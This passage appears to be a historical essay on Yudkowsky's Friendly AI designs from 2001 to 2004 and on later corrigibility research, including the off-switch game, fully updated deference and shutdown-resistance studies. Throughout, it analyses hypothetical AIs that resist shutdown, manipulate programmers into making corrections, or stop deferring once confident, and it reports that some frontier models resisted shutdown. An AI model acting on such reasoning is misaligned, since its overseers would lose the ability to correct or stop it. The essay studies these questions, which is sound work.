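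A young AI also has only the programmers' word that they are reliable. Yudkowsky accepted this circularity because a circular claim can still be true, but it limits how much the AI can trust them. If the AI later reads about human nature and finds a 0.2% chance that the programmers are badly deluded about their own reliability, their word alone can never make it more than 99.8% confident of anything. Their assurances can't remove that doubt, because deluded programmers would say the same things.

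Uncertainty about the target is also supposed to make the AI want to keep its programmers around. If a future has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, then

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

so the future has an 81% chance of being Friendly. (This is really a minimum, since a future could turn out well even if the description is wrong.) In most decisions the doubt about the description makes no difference, because it lowers every option by the same proportion. It does matter when an option would cut the AI off from further information, for example by getting rid of the people who could tell it more.

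Yudkowsky illustrated this with an AI that can't tell whether Friendliness is X or Y. If it asks, it has a 90% chance of choosing correctly, whichever is true, compared with 50% if it doesn't ask. The AI can therefore see that asking is worthwhile before it knows what the answer will be.

### Four attempts at "Love thy mommy and daddy"

Yudkowsky wrote four short dialogues to show why the structure of the goal system matters. Each begins with a programmer telling his AI to love its mommy and daddy, which the AI misunderstands as a reason to turn the Universe into copies of him.

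In the opening version, the AI's goal is fixed. The programmer protests that this isn't what he meant by love, but the AI sees no reason to care what he meant. Revising its goal would mean fewer copies of the programmer, so the AI goes ahead. The AI with three supergoals protected G3 for the same reason.

The programmer then tries to fix this by putting a new goal above the others, which the AI interprets as maximizing his satisfaction with its goal system. It immediately gives up on the copies and proposes to rewire his brain to make him as satisfied as possible. He objects, but the AI expects the rewiring to remove his objection along with the rest of his dissatisfaction. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a more general form of this failure, in which an agent that learns from human corrections can gain an incentive to manipulate people into making corrections that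 raise its score.

Next, the programmer rebuilds the system with causal validity semantics, under which the AI treats its whole design as the product of fallible human intentions. The AI now gives weight to his words because he usually has a fairly good idea of what an ideal moral reasoner would want, not because his saying something makes it right. It also understands that if he changes his mind, he has probably learned something. It agrees to revise its goals at once, but it has already transformed the Midwest during the conversation.

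For the last attempt, the programmer integrates external reference semantics better and adds ethical injunctions, rules the AI keeps because it knows its own reasoning may be faulty. He also runs several wisdom tournaments, in which the AI works out what it would have done if it had been slower, biased or misinformed. The AI still thinks it should probably make the copies. But it has been wrong about its goals before, and a ten-second delay would do far less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake, so it asks the programmer, who says no.

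The AIs in the last two versions both accept correction, but only the last one knows when to ask for it. To know that, it must already understand that destroying the Midwest would be a very large mistake, so this knowledge is part of the correct content the AI needs from the start.

### Repairing the theory behind the design

Yudkowsky explained causal validity semantics with the example of an AI that wants to type the word "friendly". It types "f" and "r", and then something unplanned puts a "q" on the screen. Unless there is reason to think "frqendly" is a better word, the AI deletes the "q" and continues, restoring the result its plan would have produced without the accident.

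The AI applies this reasoning to its own creation. Its programmers' intentions led to a design, then code, and finally a working mind. A typing error, a bug, a stray particle that flips a bit in memory, or a bad theory of how to build an AI can interfere along the way. In each case, the AI tries to work out what its makers would have produced without the interference, and rewrites itself to match.

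The training would start with typing errors. A programmer would type "You have been Fierndly", correct it, and explain that her finger had slipped, so that the AI learned to distinguish what she meant from what she typed. Later she would correct a decision she had based on a false belief, and the AI would learn that her thinking can also go wrong. By the end, it should be able to examine the rules she uses to reason about morality, which Yudkowsky thought it could best learn from philosophical conversations with her.

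Every part of the design was open to correction. Yudkowsky imagined that a later researcher might write *Creating Friendlier AI*, with a different philosophy and a better architecture, and he wanted an AI built from his own book to rebuild itself to match the new one. If the programmers came to regret causal validity semantics itself, the AI should ideally remove that too. He kept a version of this idea in 2004, when he proposed a first procedure that may replace itself.

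Creating Friendly AI also describes a much harder test, a "philosophical crisis", in which the AI discovers something that invalidates most of what its programmers taught it. Ordinary mistakes needn't have this effect. If the programmers were wrong about one moral question, the methods of reasoning they taught may still be sound, and the AI can use those methods to find the mistake. A deliberate lie is worse, because the programmers may also have tampered with whatever would expose it. If the AI catches them telling further lies to protect the first, and the subject is basic to its goals, it may have to doubt nearly everything. The discovery counts as a philosophical crisis only if the AI is also right, meaning that a person with sound moral reasoning would check its argument and find no error.

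Yudkowsky argued against an AI in this position abandoning human morality and looking for a better one by itself, because the AI got its own standards from people. If human moral thinking is rotten throughout, so are the standards by which the AI condemns it, and an AI that claims to have a purpose from elsewhere must explain where it came from. This is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it gives the AI no reason to obey anybody. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the AI need not follow human orders or serve a human purpose just because humans built it.

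Yudkowsky hoped that renormalization, the mutual testing of principles, would let the AI's morality grow back if someone deleted part of it. But he saw that if someone deleted all of it, the record of what the programmers had typed wouldn't restore it, because a mind without goals has no reason to care about that record. The best he could hope for then was an orderly shutdown, which the programmers would have to arrange in advance.

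### Whose judgement the AI follows

In the third dialogue, the AI says that its goals should come from "what a sane FP wants" (FP is the Friendship programmer). If its goals and what it has learned about the causes of moral beliefs give no answer, it should do what its programmers would do, or what a normative human would ask. Creating Friendly AI uses "normative human" to mean a person whose moral reasoning is free of factual error and rationalization. The AI aims to become the Friendly AI that such a person would have built.

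The real programmers have no permanent authority. Yudkowsky wrote in his FAQ that a finished Friendly AI would refuse any request from a programmer that it would refuse from anyone else. The programmers matter early on because they provide the best available evidence of what better-informed and more honest people would say.

A year later, on the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky had to explain what the AI should do if its programmers are horrified by it. He compared two cases. In one, the programmers have built a machine like those in the first three dialogues, and their horror shows that they left something out. In the other, selfish programmers discover that their AI has reasoned its way to altruism and won't make them kings of the world, so their horror shows only that they are selfish. He distinguished the cases by asking what the programmers would think if they became more intelligent. The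 first group would still believe the AI was wrong, while the second would change their minds.

An immature AI can't answer that question reliably, so Yudkowsky wanted it to assume that its programmers are right when they are horrified. If it gives in to programmers who are wrong, people can probably recover from the error, but overriding programmers who are right could be irreversible. He meant the AI to keep this rule for somewhat longer than seems necessary and then outgrow it. In an imaginary conversation he wrote to explain the rule, the AI at first can't hold it firmly enough, because it would conclude from its own foundations that it was right. Admitting that any belief might be false doesn't help much, since the programmers' beliefs might be false too. The AI accepts the rule only after the programmer points out that if it can see the programmers' mistake now, it will probably still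 see it after cooperating for a while.

Alongside this deference to improved judgement, Creating Friendly AI sets a working goal called volition-based Friendliness, which is to fulfil people's requests and do nothing to them against their will. Yudkowsky's FAQ adds that the AI does what you ask only if it hurts nobody else. The glossary applies the same idea to the "Sysop", a superintelligence that runs the Solar System like an operating system. The Sysop does whatever the inhabitants ask, within rules that forbid killing others, taking more than one's share of resources, or upgrading people's minds against their will.

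These descriptions refer to people's actual requests and consent. The Sysop can't upgrade someone because she would be glad of it afterwards, or because a wiser version of her would agree. Another of Yudkowsky's examples adds a small qualification. He suggested that it might not be unfriendly for a doctor to give a terminally ill patient a lethal injection if the patient had asked for it explicitly and with informed consent. The patient has to understand the choice, but the AI would still have to wait for her to make it.

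In 2001, people's present wishes governed how the AI treated them, and idealized judgement governed what the AI would eventually value. Yudkowsky put the fulfilment of requests into his final recipe so that the AI would behave well while it worked out something better. The protection for actual consent was therefore open to revision. He expected it to survive because he thought respect for other people's volition followed from the demand that unequal treatment have a reason. But if the AI's idealized judge had disagreed, the design had no separate rule to preserve that protection.

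### When the AI already knows what they will say

The programmer's approval raised the AI's confidence from 90% to 99.86% because the AI didn't know what she would say. If it had been certain she would approve, it would already have taken her approval into account, and hearing it would have changed nothing. A sufficiently intelligent AI could predict with certainty everything its makers might ever tell it. It would then lose the reason to listen that uncertainty was supposed to give it.

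Yudkowsky named this point the Bayesian Boundary, and conceded that beyond it "it is not the actual programmer inputs that matter", but whether the influences that would have moved the programmers also move the AI. If the programmers would have given an instruction for valid reasons, the AI follows it without being told. He expected almost all of the injunctions and anchors to have broken down by then, and did not think this was cause for alarm, because they were meant to protect against a stupidity that the AI had outgrown.

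This works if the AI has learned correctly what a valid reason is. Suppose it wrongly classes people's attachment to their own bodies as a rationalization. It accurately predicts that the programmers will beg it not to upload them all into computers, but it also predicts that a normative human wouldn't mind. Because it expected their pleas, it learns nothing from them. The AI then dismisses a sensible objection by appealing to the idealized programmer, which was meant to keep it from obeying foolish instructions.

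The protection therefore has to work before the boundary. Yudkowsky proposed a "controlled ascent", in which the AI slows down so that its makers can catch up. A program that normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day would stop after 50,000 unchecked improvements and call the programmers. At 51,000 it would save its state and shut down. A simple AI would have this rule in its code, but a more mature one would notice the restriction and have to agree with it. He thought such delays were possible only until the AI crossed the boundary, and admitted he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during one.

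He also warned that external reference semantics isn't enough by itself to make an AI safe. An AI may know every sentence its programmers could say and still have a structural fault that none of those sentences would repair. His answer was causal validity semantics, which has the AI look for such faults.

### The off switch and fully updated deference

Later researchers turned the 2001 idea into mathematics. An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people responsible. Nate Soares and colleagues set out conditions for this in 2015, which Carey (2017) summarizes in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. The AI should have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, but no incentive to press the button itself or to prevent others from pressing it. It should have an incentive to build other agents only if they obey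 the button too. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes two approaches. One tries to make the AI indifferent to being switched off, and the other makes it uncertain about its goal. The second is close to what Yudkowsky had proposed.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It has a plan worth *U* to her, which may be negative. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the plan and let her decide. If she always allows good plans and stops bad ones, the advantage of letting her decide is

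E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the plan might be good and might be bad.

Suppose the plan has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. Letting her decide is worth 9, because she will stop the plan if it is bad. If the robot then learns enough to be 99.9% sure the plan is good, acting is worth 9.94 and asking is worth 9.99, so her veto adds only 0.05. If she also makes the wrong decision 1% of the time, asking falls to about 9.89 and the robot does better to ignore her, though at its original 90% confidence it would still have asked.

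Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result that a robot certain about what a person wants has reason to defer only if that person never chooses wrongly. Failing to defer isn't always a defect. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the same reasoning applies to adults once the machine's judgment is sufficiently better than theirs.

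Uncertainty isn't enough either if the AI is uncertain about the wrong thing. Carey gave an AI the choice between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the AI thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54. This AI still doesn't know which value is the true one, but because both look better than the safe action, it takes the risk and ignores an instruction to shut down. The −50 outcome happens in 5% of all cases and lowers the average by 2.5, more than the remaining cases can make up. If the programmers hard-code the AI to obey the instruction, people can get an average of 0.9 instead. That protection also fails if the AI finds a way around the shutdown button.

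Carey concluded that an AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and that approximations and bugs make this unrealistic. Yudkowsky had sought similar uncertainty in 2001, when he wanted the AI to doubt its architecture as well as its goals. But he described only how such an AI would behave and gave no algorithm for producing that behavior.

Yudkowsky later made the most general case against relying on uncertainty. His article *updated deference*, from about 2017, describes an AI that is unsure which of several goals is right and knows that its makers have a better idea of the answer. Letting them switch it off and take over looks better than acting on a guess. But the AI could also stay on, learn what it can from watching people, and then pursue the goal itself. Once it has "fully updated" in this way, it has no reason left to defer, and because it can foresee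 this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a comic example. People try to build an AI that learns their preferences, but accidentally build one whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. They try to switch it off, and argue that it needs them because it doesn't know the color. The AI asks, they tell it the color is red, and it has no further use for them.

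Preventing the AI from ever learning enough would not keep it deferring to people. If it can learn nothing about the right goal from their behavior, it has no reason to leave matters to them. If it believes that some doubt can never be resolved, it will average over the possibilities and pursue the average as a fixed goal. *Updated deference* extends the problem to the rule by which the AI learns its goals: an AI with a bad learning rule will resist having it replaced, just as the AI in 2001 resisted losing G3. This is a problem for causal validity semantics, which was supposed to let programmers repair the rule, because the AI would judge the repair by the rule it already had.

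Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, replied in Astral Codex Ten that the paperclip AI is certain of something false, which should never happen to an AI that starts with a broad enough range of possibilities. Such an AI will act cautiously and ask permission while it has real doubt. He added that a small error needn't be fatal. If the AI's final goal gives people 99.9% of what the right goal would, they are probably far better off than without its help.

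Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also thought that any learning rule people currently know how to write would end up far from human values, and that a perfect rule would produce an AI that doesn't need correction but still wouldn't allow it. Astral Codex Ten identified the crux as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. Russell's reply is strong where the AI has considered the truth as a possibility and can learn it from people. It doesn't provide an off switch when the builders most need one, which is when they have left the truth out of the possibilities the AI considers.

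### Where the argument stands in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work no longer relies on uncertainty alone to make an AI defer to people. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had already said that deference might hold even when an AI believes it understands better than people what is right, or what they will later prefer. This is almost the reverse of the 2001 plan, in which the AI was to stop deferring once it understood better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) still treats uncertainty as necessary, but adds that a shutdown command must take strict priority, so that no amount of success at other tasks can outweigh it.

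*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) removes the incentive to resist more directly. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it rejected a shutdown signal. It receives that amount whether or not it rejects the signal, plus a bonus if it accepts. In one set of tests in a small simulated world, agents trained this way accepted shutdown about 89% of the time, compared with 9% for agents that simply got a large reward for shutting down. These agents can accept shutdown without believing that their makers know better. The method depends on the agent predicting its reward reasonably accurately, and results from a toy world are weak evidence about machines that can outwit their makers.

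Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish have since found that unfinished tasks can lead some frontier language models to resist shutdown, according to *ShutdownMod* (2026), which describes a method for turning records of AI behavior into shutdown tests. This fits the reasoning about G3, but those models weren't built on the 2001 design, so their behavior can't show whether that design would have worked.

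Researchers also disagree about how much to require of an agent. The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants agents that shut down on request and don't try to prevent or cause the request. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires the agent to behave well only in specified circumstances, and allows it to encourage people to shut it down if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. *The Veto Variable* (2026) presents the off-switch result and Carey's objection alongside AI researcher Paul Christiano's hope that training which rewards deference and penalizes avoiding shutdown might make corrigibility stable.

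*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) finds no demonstrated technical method that would make it impossible for an AI far more capable than people to get around its controls. But it allows that such an AI might endorse correction through its own reasoning, because it sees the value of human trust and legitimate institutions. This possibility is close to what Yudkowsky wanted in 2001. It leaves open whether such reasoning would be a separate solution or the result of the AI's makers having already given it the right values.

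## 2002 to early 2004: how the design was defended and revised

Yudkowsky spent much of the next three years explaining the 2001 design on the SL4 mailing list. In June 2002, in reply to questions from a list member called Anand, he said he had written *Creating Friendly AI* to answer "How can you make sure that it doesn't matter who the programmers are?" People tended instead to read it as an account of how to stop machines from turning against humans.

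He gave two reasons for asking this. A seed AI might last forever, so if small differences between programmers could grow into large differences in the outcome, any flaw in the programmers would endanger everyone. He also thought the future belongs to humanity, and that a team whose AI favored the team's own morality would be stealing it. From this he drew what he called the Law of Programmer Symmetry, under which a team should use only a method that it would be comfortable seeing a different team follow.

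### The best possible programmer

Yudkowsky summarized the method in one instruction to the AI: "Be the AI that the best possible programmer would have built." Someone named Rafal, most likely the list member Rafal Smigrodzki, had once asked what happens if there is no single best programmer. Yudkowsky accepted that there might be a space of equally good programmers. In that case, he said, the AI should become what a typical one of them would have built and ignore where its real makers fall within that space.

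Suppose that several equally good moralities differ in how much weight they give to animals, and that the team's own view is at the high end. The AI can't adopt the team's view just because that view is among the best, since another team could say the same about a view at the low end.

This weakens the 2001 claim that a team would build "the Friendly AI", and Yudkowsky credited Rafal with the question behind it. The design could accommodate the change because the 2001 conditions for sufficient convergence already allowed some matters to remain unsettled. But the change removed an easy defense against charges of favoritism, which was that the AI had reached the only right answer. If there are several right answers, people who would have preferred another one have to accept that the AI chose fairly.

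Anand also asked what evidence cognitive science had for shared traits in moral thinking. Yudkowsky referred him to Tooby and Cosmides, whose evolutionary argument the book already used, and added that the AI could also learn from causes other than evolved traits. He claimed only that some shared traits exist, without saying which. The case for convergence therefore had no more evidence in 2002 than in 2001.

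### Should the AI have a morality of its own?

When Anand asked about volition-based Friendliness, the working goal of fulfilling people's requests, Yudkowsky called it the best model of morality that "Yudkowsky-2001 could come up with". He said it was still current, but he was moving away from it in the same email.

Before 2001 Yudkowsky had favored a morality based on life, truth and joy. He gave it up because people can legitimately disagree about these things. He thought that if someone says "I want to die", that person's opinion overrides the value he saw in their life. So he made freedom the central good. By June 2002 he was leaning slightly towards an AI that respects freedom but also has its own idea of what is good.

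That raised the problem of where the AI's idea should come from. The AI could take a majority vote of people's moral views, or develop a typical personal morality from the space of equally good ones. Yudkowsky leaned towards the second. In 2001 he had wanted a majority vote to settle basic fairness, but now he doubted that following a vote was the same as having a morality. He wanted the AI to be at least as good as a human mind copied into a computer, and such a mind would have moral views of its own that could grow.

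This change of mind is documented, along with Yudkowsky's reasons, and it moved him away from the approach of Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which has the AI act on humanity's predicted wishes. As late as May 2003, he still wanted "a real mind in the humane frame of reference". Neither the 2002 emails nor the 2003 reply explains why he later reversed himself.

The June email also describes how an AI might get from its programmers' values to humanity's. Yudkowsky compared a programmer's moral judgement to a molecule that is unique to her but made of atoms nearly everyone shares. One atom might be the emotion that makes helping others feel good. The AI models her reasoning, raises this emotion to a typical or maximal strength, and works out the moral philosophy that would result. If the programmers recognize that philosophy as a stronger and more altruistic version of their own, the AI can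 tentatively conclude that their statements were moral *because* they were altruistic. After enough steps like this, the programmers may come to trust the AI's judgement over theirs, at which point it is time to launch. But the programmers decide which settings count as an improvement, so their starting values still matter.

All this requires a mature AI, and the fast takeoff might come before the AI matures. In that case, Yudkowsky suggested, the programmers could describe the whole process of moral development to the young AI and leave the target largely undefined. Once superintelligent, the AI would simulate how a typical development would have gone and take its goal from the result. This is the closest idea in the 2002 emails to the 2004 plan, because in both the programmers specify a process and the AI works out the result.

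### What if wiser people all became selfish?

Six days later, Yudkowsky posted the imaginary conversation about horrified programmers, in which an AI called Aileen talks with one of her makers. She also asks him what she should do if intelligence enhancement makes every human selfish and destroys whatever supported their altruism.

The programmer first asks whether the enhanced people would all want the same thing. They wouldn't, because each of them says "me first" and means a different person. So he tells Aileen to look beyond the people who built her and, at a minimum, to respect all six billion living humans equally. He is slightly less sure that she should also value everyone who will exist later. Aileen points out that the enhanced humans would all agree that those future people are worth nothing. He says she should defy even that unanimous conclusion, but that he feels "highly tentative"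 about it, and asks her to check with a programmer before she bases anything on his answer.

In June 2002, Yudkowsky used idealized judgement to decide between programmers and their AI, but was willing to overrule it when it went against people in general. This limit is sensible, but it requires a standard for recognizing when reflection has gone wrong, and that standard can't simply be what people would think after more reflection.

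Aileen also works out that her programmers are more likely to be wrong if they contradict their earlier advice on spotting mistakes just to make her agree with them. The programmer accepts this, which gives her some protection against makers who change the rules to suit themselves.

Yudkowsky warned that a team having such a conversation in earnest would be "WAY BEHIND" in teaching its AI. But he was tentatively ready to call the design "structurally inescapable", meaning that anything he could imagine going wrong should also look wrong to the AI, because it would see him as a fallible programmer. His evidence was that he had felt ready to say this since 2000 and hadn't changed his mind, which shows only that he had found no hole in the design himself.

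### Hibbard's critique and Yudkowsky's reply

In his critique of May 2003, Hibbard listed terms that the Institute's guidelines left without a rigorous standard, including "valid", "good", "programmers' intentions" and "mistaken". The lack of a standard for "mistaken" is perhaps the most damaging, since an AI with the wrong idea of a mistake will make the wrong corrections to itself.

Yudkowsky answered the next day: "Yes, I know. CFAI [*Creating Friendly AI*] is confessedly incomplete." A finished theory, he wrote, would have to use only things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. He found it alarming that he didn't yet have the full specification. This position is much humbler than "structurally inescapable", although his "I know" suggests that he had reached it before Hibbard wrote. A year later the Institute's bulletin,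 *The SIAI Voice*, described the 2001 text as an "informal precursor" to a formal theory still in progress (Emerson 2004).

They did not resolve their disagreement about politics. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any rules from Congress would be unworkable, and expected the most advanced projects to attract the researchers best able to make AI Friendly. Hibbard replied that researchers wouldn't choose the AI's values. The dangerous machines would be five-billion-dollar computers owned by corporations and governments, which would give them the values of profit and power. He argued that only a strong public movement and a government agency to inspect AI projects could make the owners protect everybody else. He was right that advanced AI would require a lot of money, since a few very rich companies now build the most capable systems.

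"There is nothing to fight over," Yudkowsky wrote. He argued that a project committed to a fair method representing the whole species leaves no setting for anyone to control. Anyone who knows how to give an AI values can give it representative ones, while those who don't know how will destroy themselves along with everyone else, so they are only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He also found it hard to believe that anyone skilled enough to build a Friendly AI would use the skill for something "so small and mean".

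The last step resembles his 1998 assumption that a superintelligence would do whatever it knew to be right. A team can know how to represent humanity fairly and still not want to. His other point is better. If one AI improves itself very quickly, and building it safely is extremely hard, then a team's incompetence may well kill everyone before its selfishness matters, and inspectors won't be able to tell a safe design from a fatal one.

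Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who joined the discussion, thought the two sides disagreed mainly about the speed of the takeoff. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the final rapid rise, which would leave time for regulation. Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific, enforceable rule that would help. Hibbard answered that his case was based on the danger of having no regulation, and that he was less sure how to regulate. He later drafted a rule at the Institute's request.

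Hibbard proposed training AIs to value human happiness, as shown in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such an AI, and that the training would seem to work until the AI had the power to replace people with them. Hibbard also doubted that "universal altruism" could exist, arguing that every set of values produces winners and losers.

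Hibbard doesn't seem to have changed Yudkowsky's mind about government. At the end of that month, Yudkowsky wrote that "there is no divine right of democracy." The 2004 plan draws on all of humanity, but the 2001 plan already did so by overlaying everyone's preferences, so the idea need not have come from Hibbard.

The reply did extend the idea of fairness, however. In 2001 the AI's morality was supposed to be independent of its programmers, and in 2003 Yudkowsky wanted it to be independent of their century as well. He recalled that at the start of the twentieth century women and Black people could not vote in the United States, asked whether people today would also look like barbarians to the future, and answered "Almost certainly." He thought it would be as unfair for one civilization to fix morality for the next billion years as for one person to do so, and that the AI needed to get from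 us the ability to improve morally.

Yudkowsky made this argument for putting improved wishes above present ones in reply to a critic who expected people to fight over the AI's values. The argument leaves open how to tell improvement from change, since a later society that had brought back slavery might also look down on ours.

### From "normative" to "humane"

The reply to Hibbard also uses a new word, "humaneness". Hibbard had complained that the AI must "converge to normative altruism", the book's phrase for altruism with its errors removed. Yudkowsky answered that an infant AI would have no better "approximation to humaneness" than its programmers, and might at most have a "humane veto" over what they told it to do. He didn't define the new word or say why he had switched. It appears in neither of the June 2002 emails, so he probably adopted it in the eleven months between them and the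 reply, although he may have used it earlier elsewhere.

The thought behind it is older. In a post apparently from January 1999, *Re: The "human meaning" meme*, Yudkowsky complained that people use "human" for the species' few good qualities and "inhuman" for its bad ones. He wrote that there is good in human nature, "but there is evil as well".

Yudkowsky then defined "humane" in a message to the philosopher Nick Bostrom on another mailing list, dated 23 August 2003. Goertzel (2004) quotes the message at length in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*. Yudkowsky wrote that "human" is what we are, while "humane" is "what we, as humans, wish we were". He called Hitler a human monster and said people admire Gandhi for being remarkably humane. His examples of humaneness were compassion, curiosity, a sense of humor and the wish to be a better person. He considered tribalism just as human, but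 said it had left deep scars.

The new definition fills a gap in the 2001 design, whose normative human was free of errors but not necessarily of vengeance or tribalism. The AI can now check which of their own traits people would rather not have. If a man feels a strong urge for revenge but wishes he didn't, revenge counts as human but not humane. The test fails for someone who is proud of the urge.

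By May 2004 the Institute was describing itself in its bulletin as a community for "humane AI research". In an interview there, Yudkowsky argued that anyone who can recognize Gandhi as an ideal already shares Gandhi's moral frame of reference, though in a less advanced form. This was a new argument for convergence, based on what people admire instead of what evolution gave them. However, people admire very different heroes, including conquerors.

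### Goertzel's alternative

*Creating Friendly AI* included Goertzel's praise of the book as "the most intelligent writing about AI" he had read in years. But Goertzel (2002) doubted that an AI would keep the book's proposed goal of being good to humans. He thought that minds naturally put abstract values above concrete ones and that this goal was too concrete for the top, so an AI that kept rewriting itself would sooner or later move it down. Yudkowsky (2002) answered in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality* that goals usually involve categories at a middle level, general enough to be useful but still easy to picture. He also saw no great difficulty in stabilizing abstract goals, as long as the AI got feedback and could connect them to concrete cases.

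Neither persuaded the other. In February 2004 Goertzel (2004), in *ethics, joyous growth, etc*, treated Friendly AI as a reasonably good ethical system that needed a more abstract principle underneath it. Two weeks later, in a long essay, he settled on Voluntary Joyous Growth, the principle that the AI should maximize happiness, growth and choice. By growth he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He included choice to stop the AI from painlessly replacing unhappy people with better minds, but when two beings want incompatible things, the AI sides with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth.

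Goertzel wrote that humans can't agree about what is good now, so it would be foolish to expect them to agree about a world after superintelligence. He relied instead on "universal attractors", patterns that tend to arise in many kinds of complex system whatever their starting point. He thought joy, growth and choice were attractors, and that an AI that began with them would therefore probably keep them.

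So he replaced convergence among people with convergence among complex systems, for which he had no more evidence. He also wrote in his essay that a lust for power, if someone programmed it in, would survive self-modification because it too is simple and abstract. If so, durability is no sign that a value is good. He admitted his principle suits modern urban Americans better than most other cultures, which is awkward for a principle meant to be universal. And he hoped a broad group of people would choose the principle, so he still needed some human agreement in practice.

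Goertzel's criticism of humaneness is stronger. He argued that different ways of adding up people's wishes might give different answers, and someone has to choose the method. Most people also think that belief in God is a good part of human nature and wish to keep it, so the belief is humane by Yudkowsky's definition. Goertzel considered this belief ethically undesirable and did not want to pass it on to an AI. He knew his view could sound bad, but pointed out that most people had once accepted slavery too.

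Goertzel then considered redefining humaneness as what humans "WOULD wish they were, if they were wiser". He rejected this definition because "wiser" requires a standard beyond anything people now are or wish to be, and an AI would need values of its own before it could guide people towards wisdom. Three months later, Yudkowsky made a similar formula the goal of his AI. The two men had discussed a draft of Goertzel's essay by email, so either could have suggested the idea to the other, and Creating Friendly AI had already deferred to an improved human judge in 2001. Neither Goertzel's essay nor the Institute's May bulletin establishes where the 2004 wording came from.

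## 2004: agreement becomes something to be measured

Yudkowsky (2004) announced Coherent Extrapolated Volition in *Update to Friendly AI theory*. He joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the entire human species was happy with it, although the plan itself requires much more than a lack of objections.

In this plan, a person's volition is what they would choose with better knowledge and more reflection, which may differ from what they decide now. The AI would extrapolate, or predict, that choice for everyone alive and act where, in Yudkowsky's words, "our wishes cohere rather than interfere". He called the first procedure the initial dynamic because humanity's volition might replace it.

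Yudkowsky argued in *Creating Friendly AI* that human moralities would converge, and the design relied on his being right. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* instead gives the AI the task of finding out how far they converge.

### Spread, muddle and coherence

The AI must measure how definite a wish is before comparing it with anyone else's. Yudkowsky proposed two measures, which he described as ad hoc and expected to replace. Spread is how unpredictable a volition is. If you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and the outcome depends on quantum events or on calculations too long for anyone to finish, there is spread in your volition about bananas. Muddle is how far a volition contradicts itself. Someone who wouldn't want the banana if they got it, but would complain indignantly if they didn't, has a muddled volition.

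Taking account of people's wish to improve can increase or reduce spread. If someone hasn't decided what sort of person to become, hundreds of later decisions may depend on that one, which increases spread. But someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer, which would reduce it.

Coherence is strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that are clear and predictable on the point in question, with no strong disagreement to counter it. It rises as more people agree and as they support the wish with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people disagree, although muddled opposition counts for less.

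In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%, which could not happen in a headcount. He gave no formula, but multiplying each group's size by the strength of its preference shows how it could happen. If the 60% hold their preference a tenth as strongly as the 10% hold theirs, the larger group's total is 6 and the smaller group's is 10.

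Unlike the 2001 majority vote, this rule can favor fanatics, who often have both intense emotions and a settled philosophy. They might give up their fanaticism if they knew more and thought more, but if they didn't, the rule would give their views extra weight.

Counting the strength of people's wishes requires a common scale, as adding up their aims did in 2001. In June 2004 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the AI should ask what extrapolated humankind would decide, which is a more general question than what it would want. He pointed out that in the original mathematics of expected utility, wants are deduced from decisions. If a person's choices are consistent enough, they can be summarized by a set of numbers, but those numbers can be used to compare only that person's own options. Doubling all of Ann's numbers and leaving Bob's alone changes neither person's decisions, yet it doubles Ann's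 weight in any total. Somebody has to decide how to convert one person's numbers to another's scale, and Yudkowsky didn't propose a conversion in the essay or the post.

### Why stopping something needs less agreement

The amount of agreement determines how much the AI may do, which Yudkowsky called its influence. Preventing something takes less agreement than making something specific happen. If humanity had 1,000 possible futures, ruling out one would leave 999, and people who disagree about everything else could still pursue what they want. Steering humanity into one particular future would rule out the other 999, probably including whatever the dissenters were hoping for. The AI therefore needs more consensus as the range of futures it steers toward narrows, and less as the range it rules out narrows.

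Spread, muddle and distance all weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Distance is how hard a volition would be to explain to the person as they are now. Suppose our far-future selves have an 80% chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

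The distinction can't rest on wording, because one could describe giving everybody cheesecake as preventing a world in which somebody lacks it. Comparing how many futures each action rules out is better, though it requires a way to divide up and count futures.

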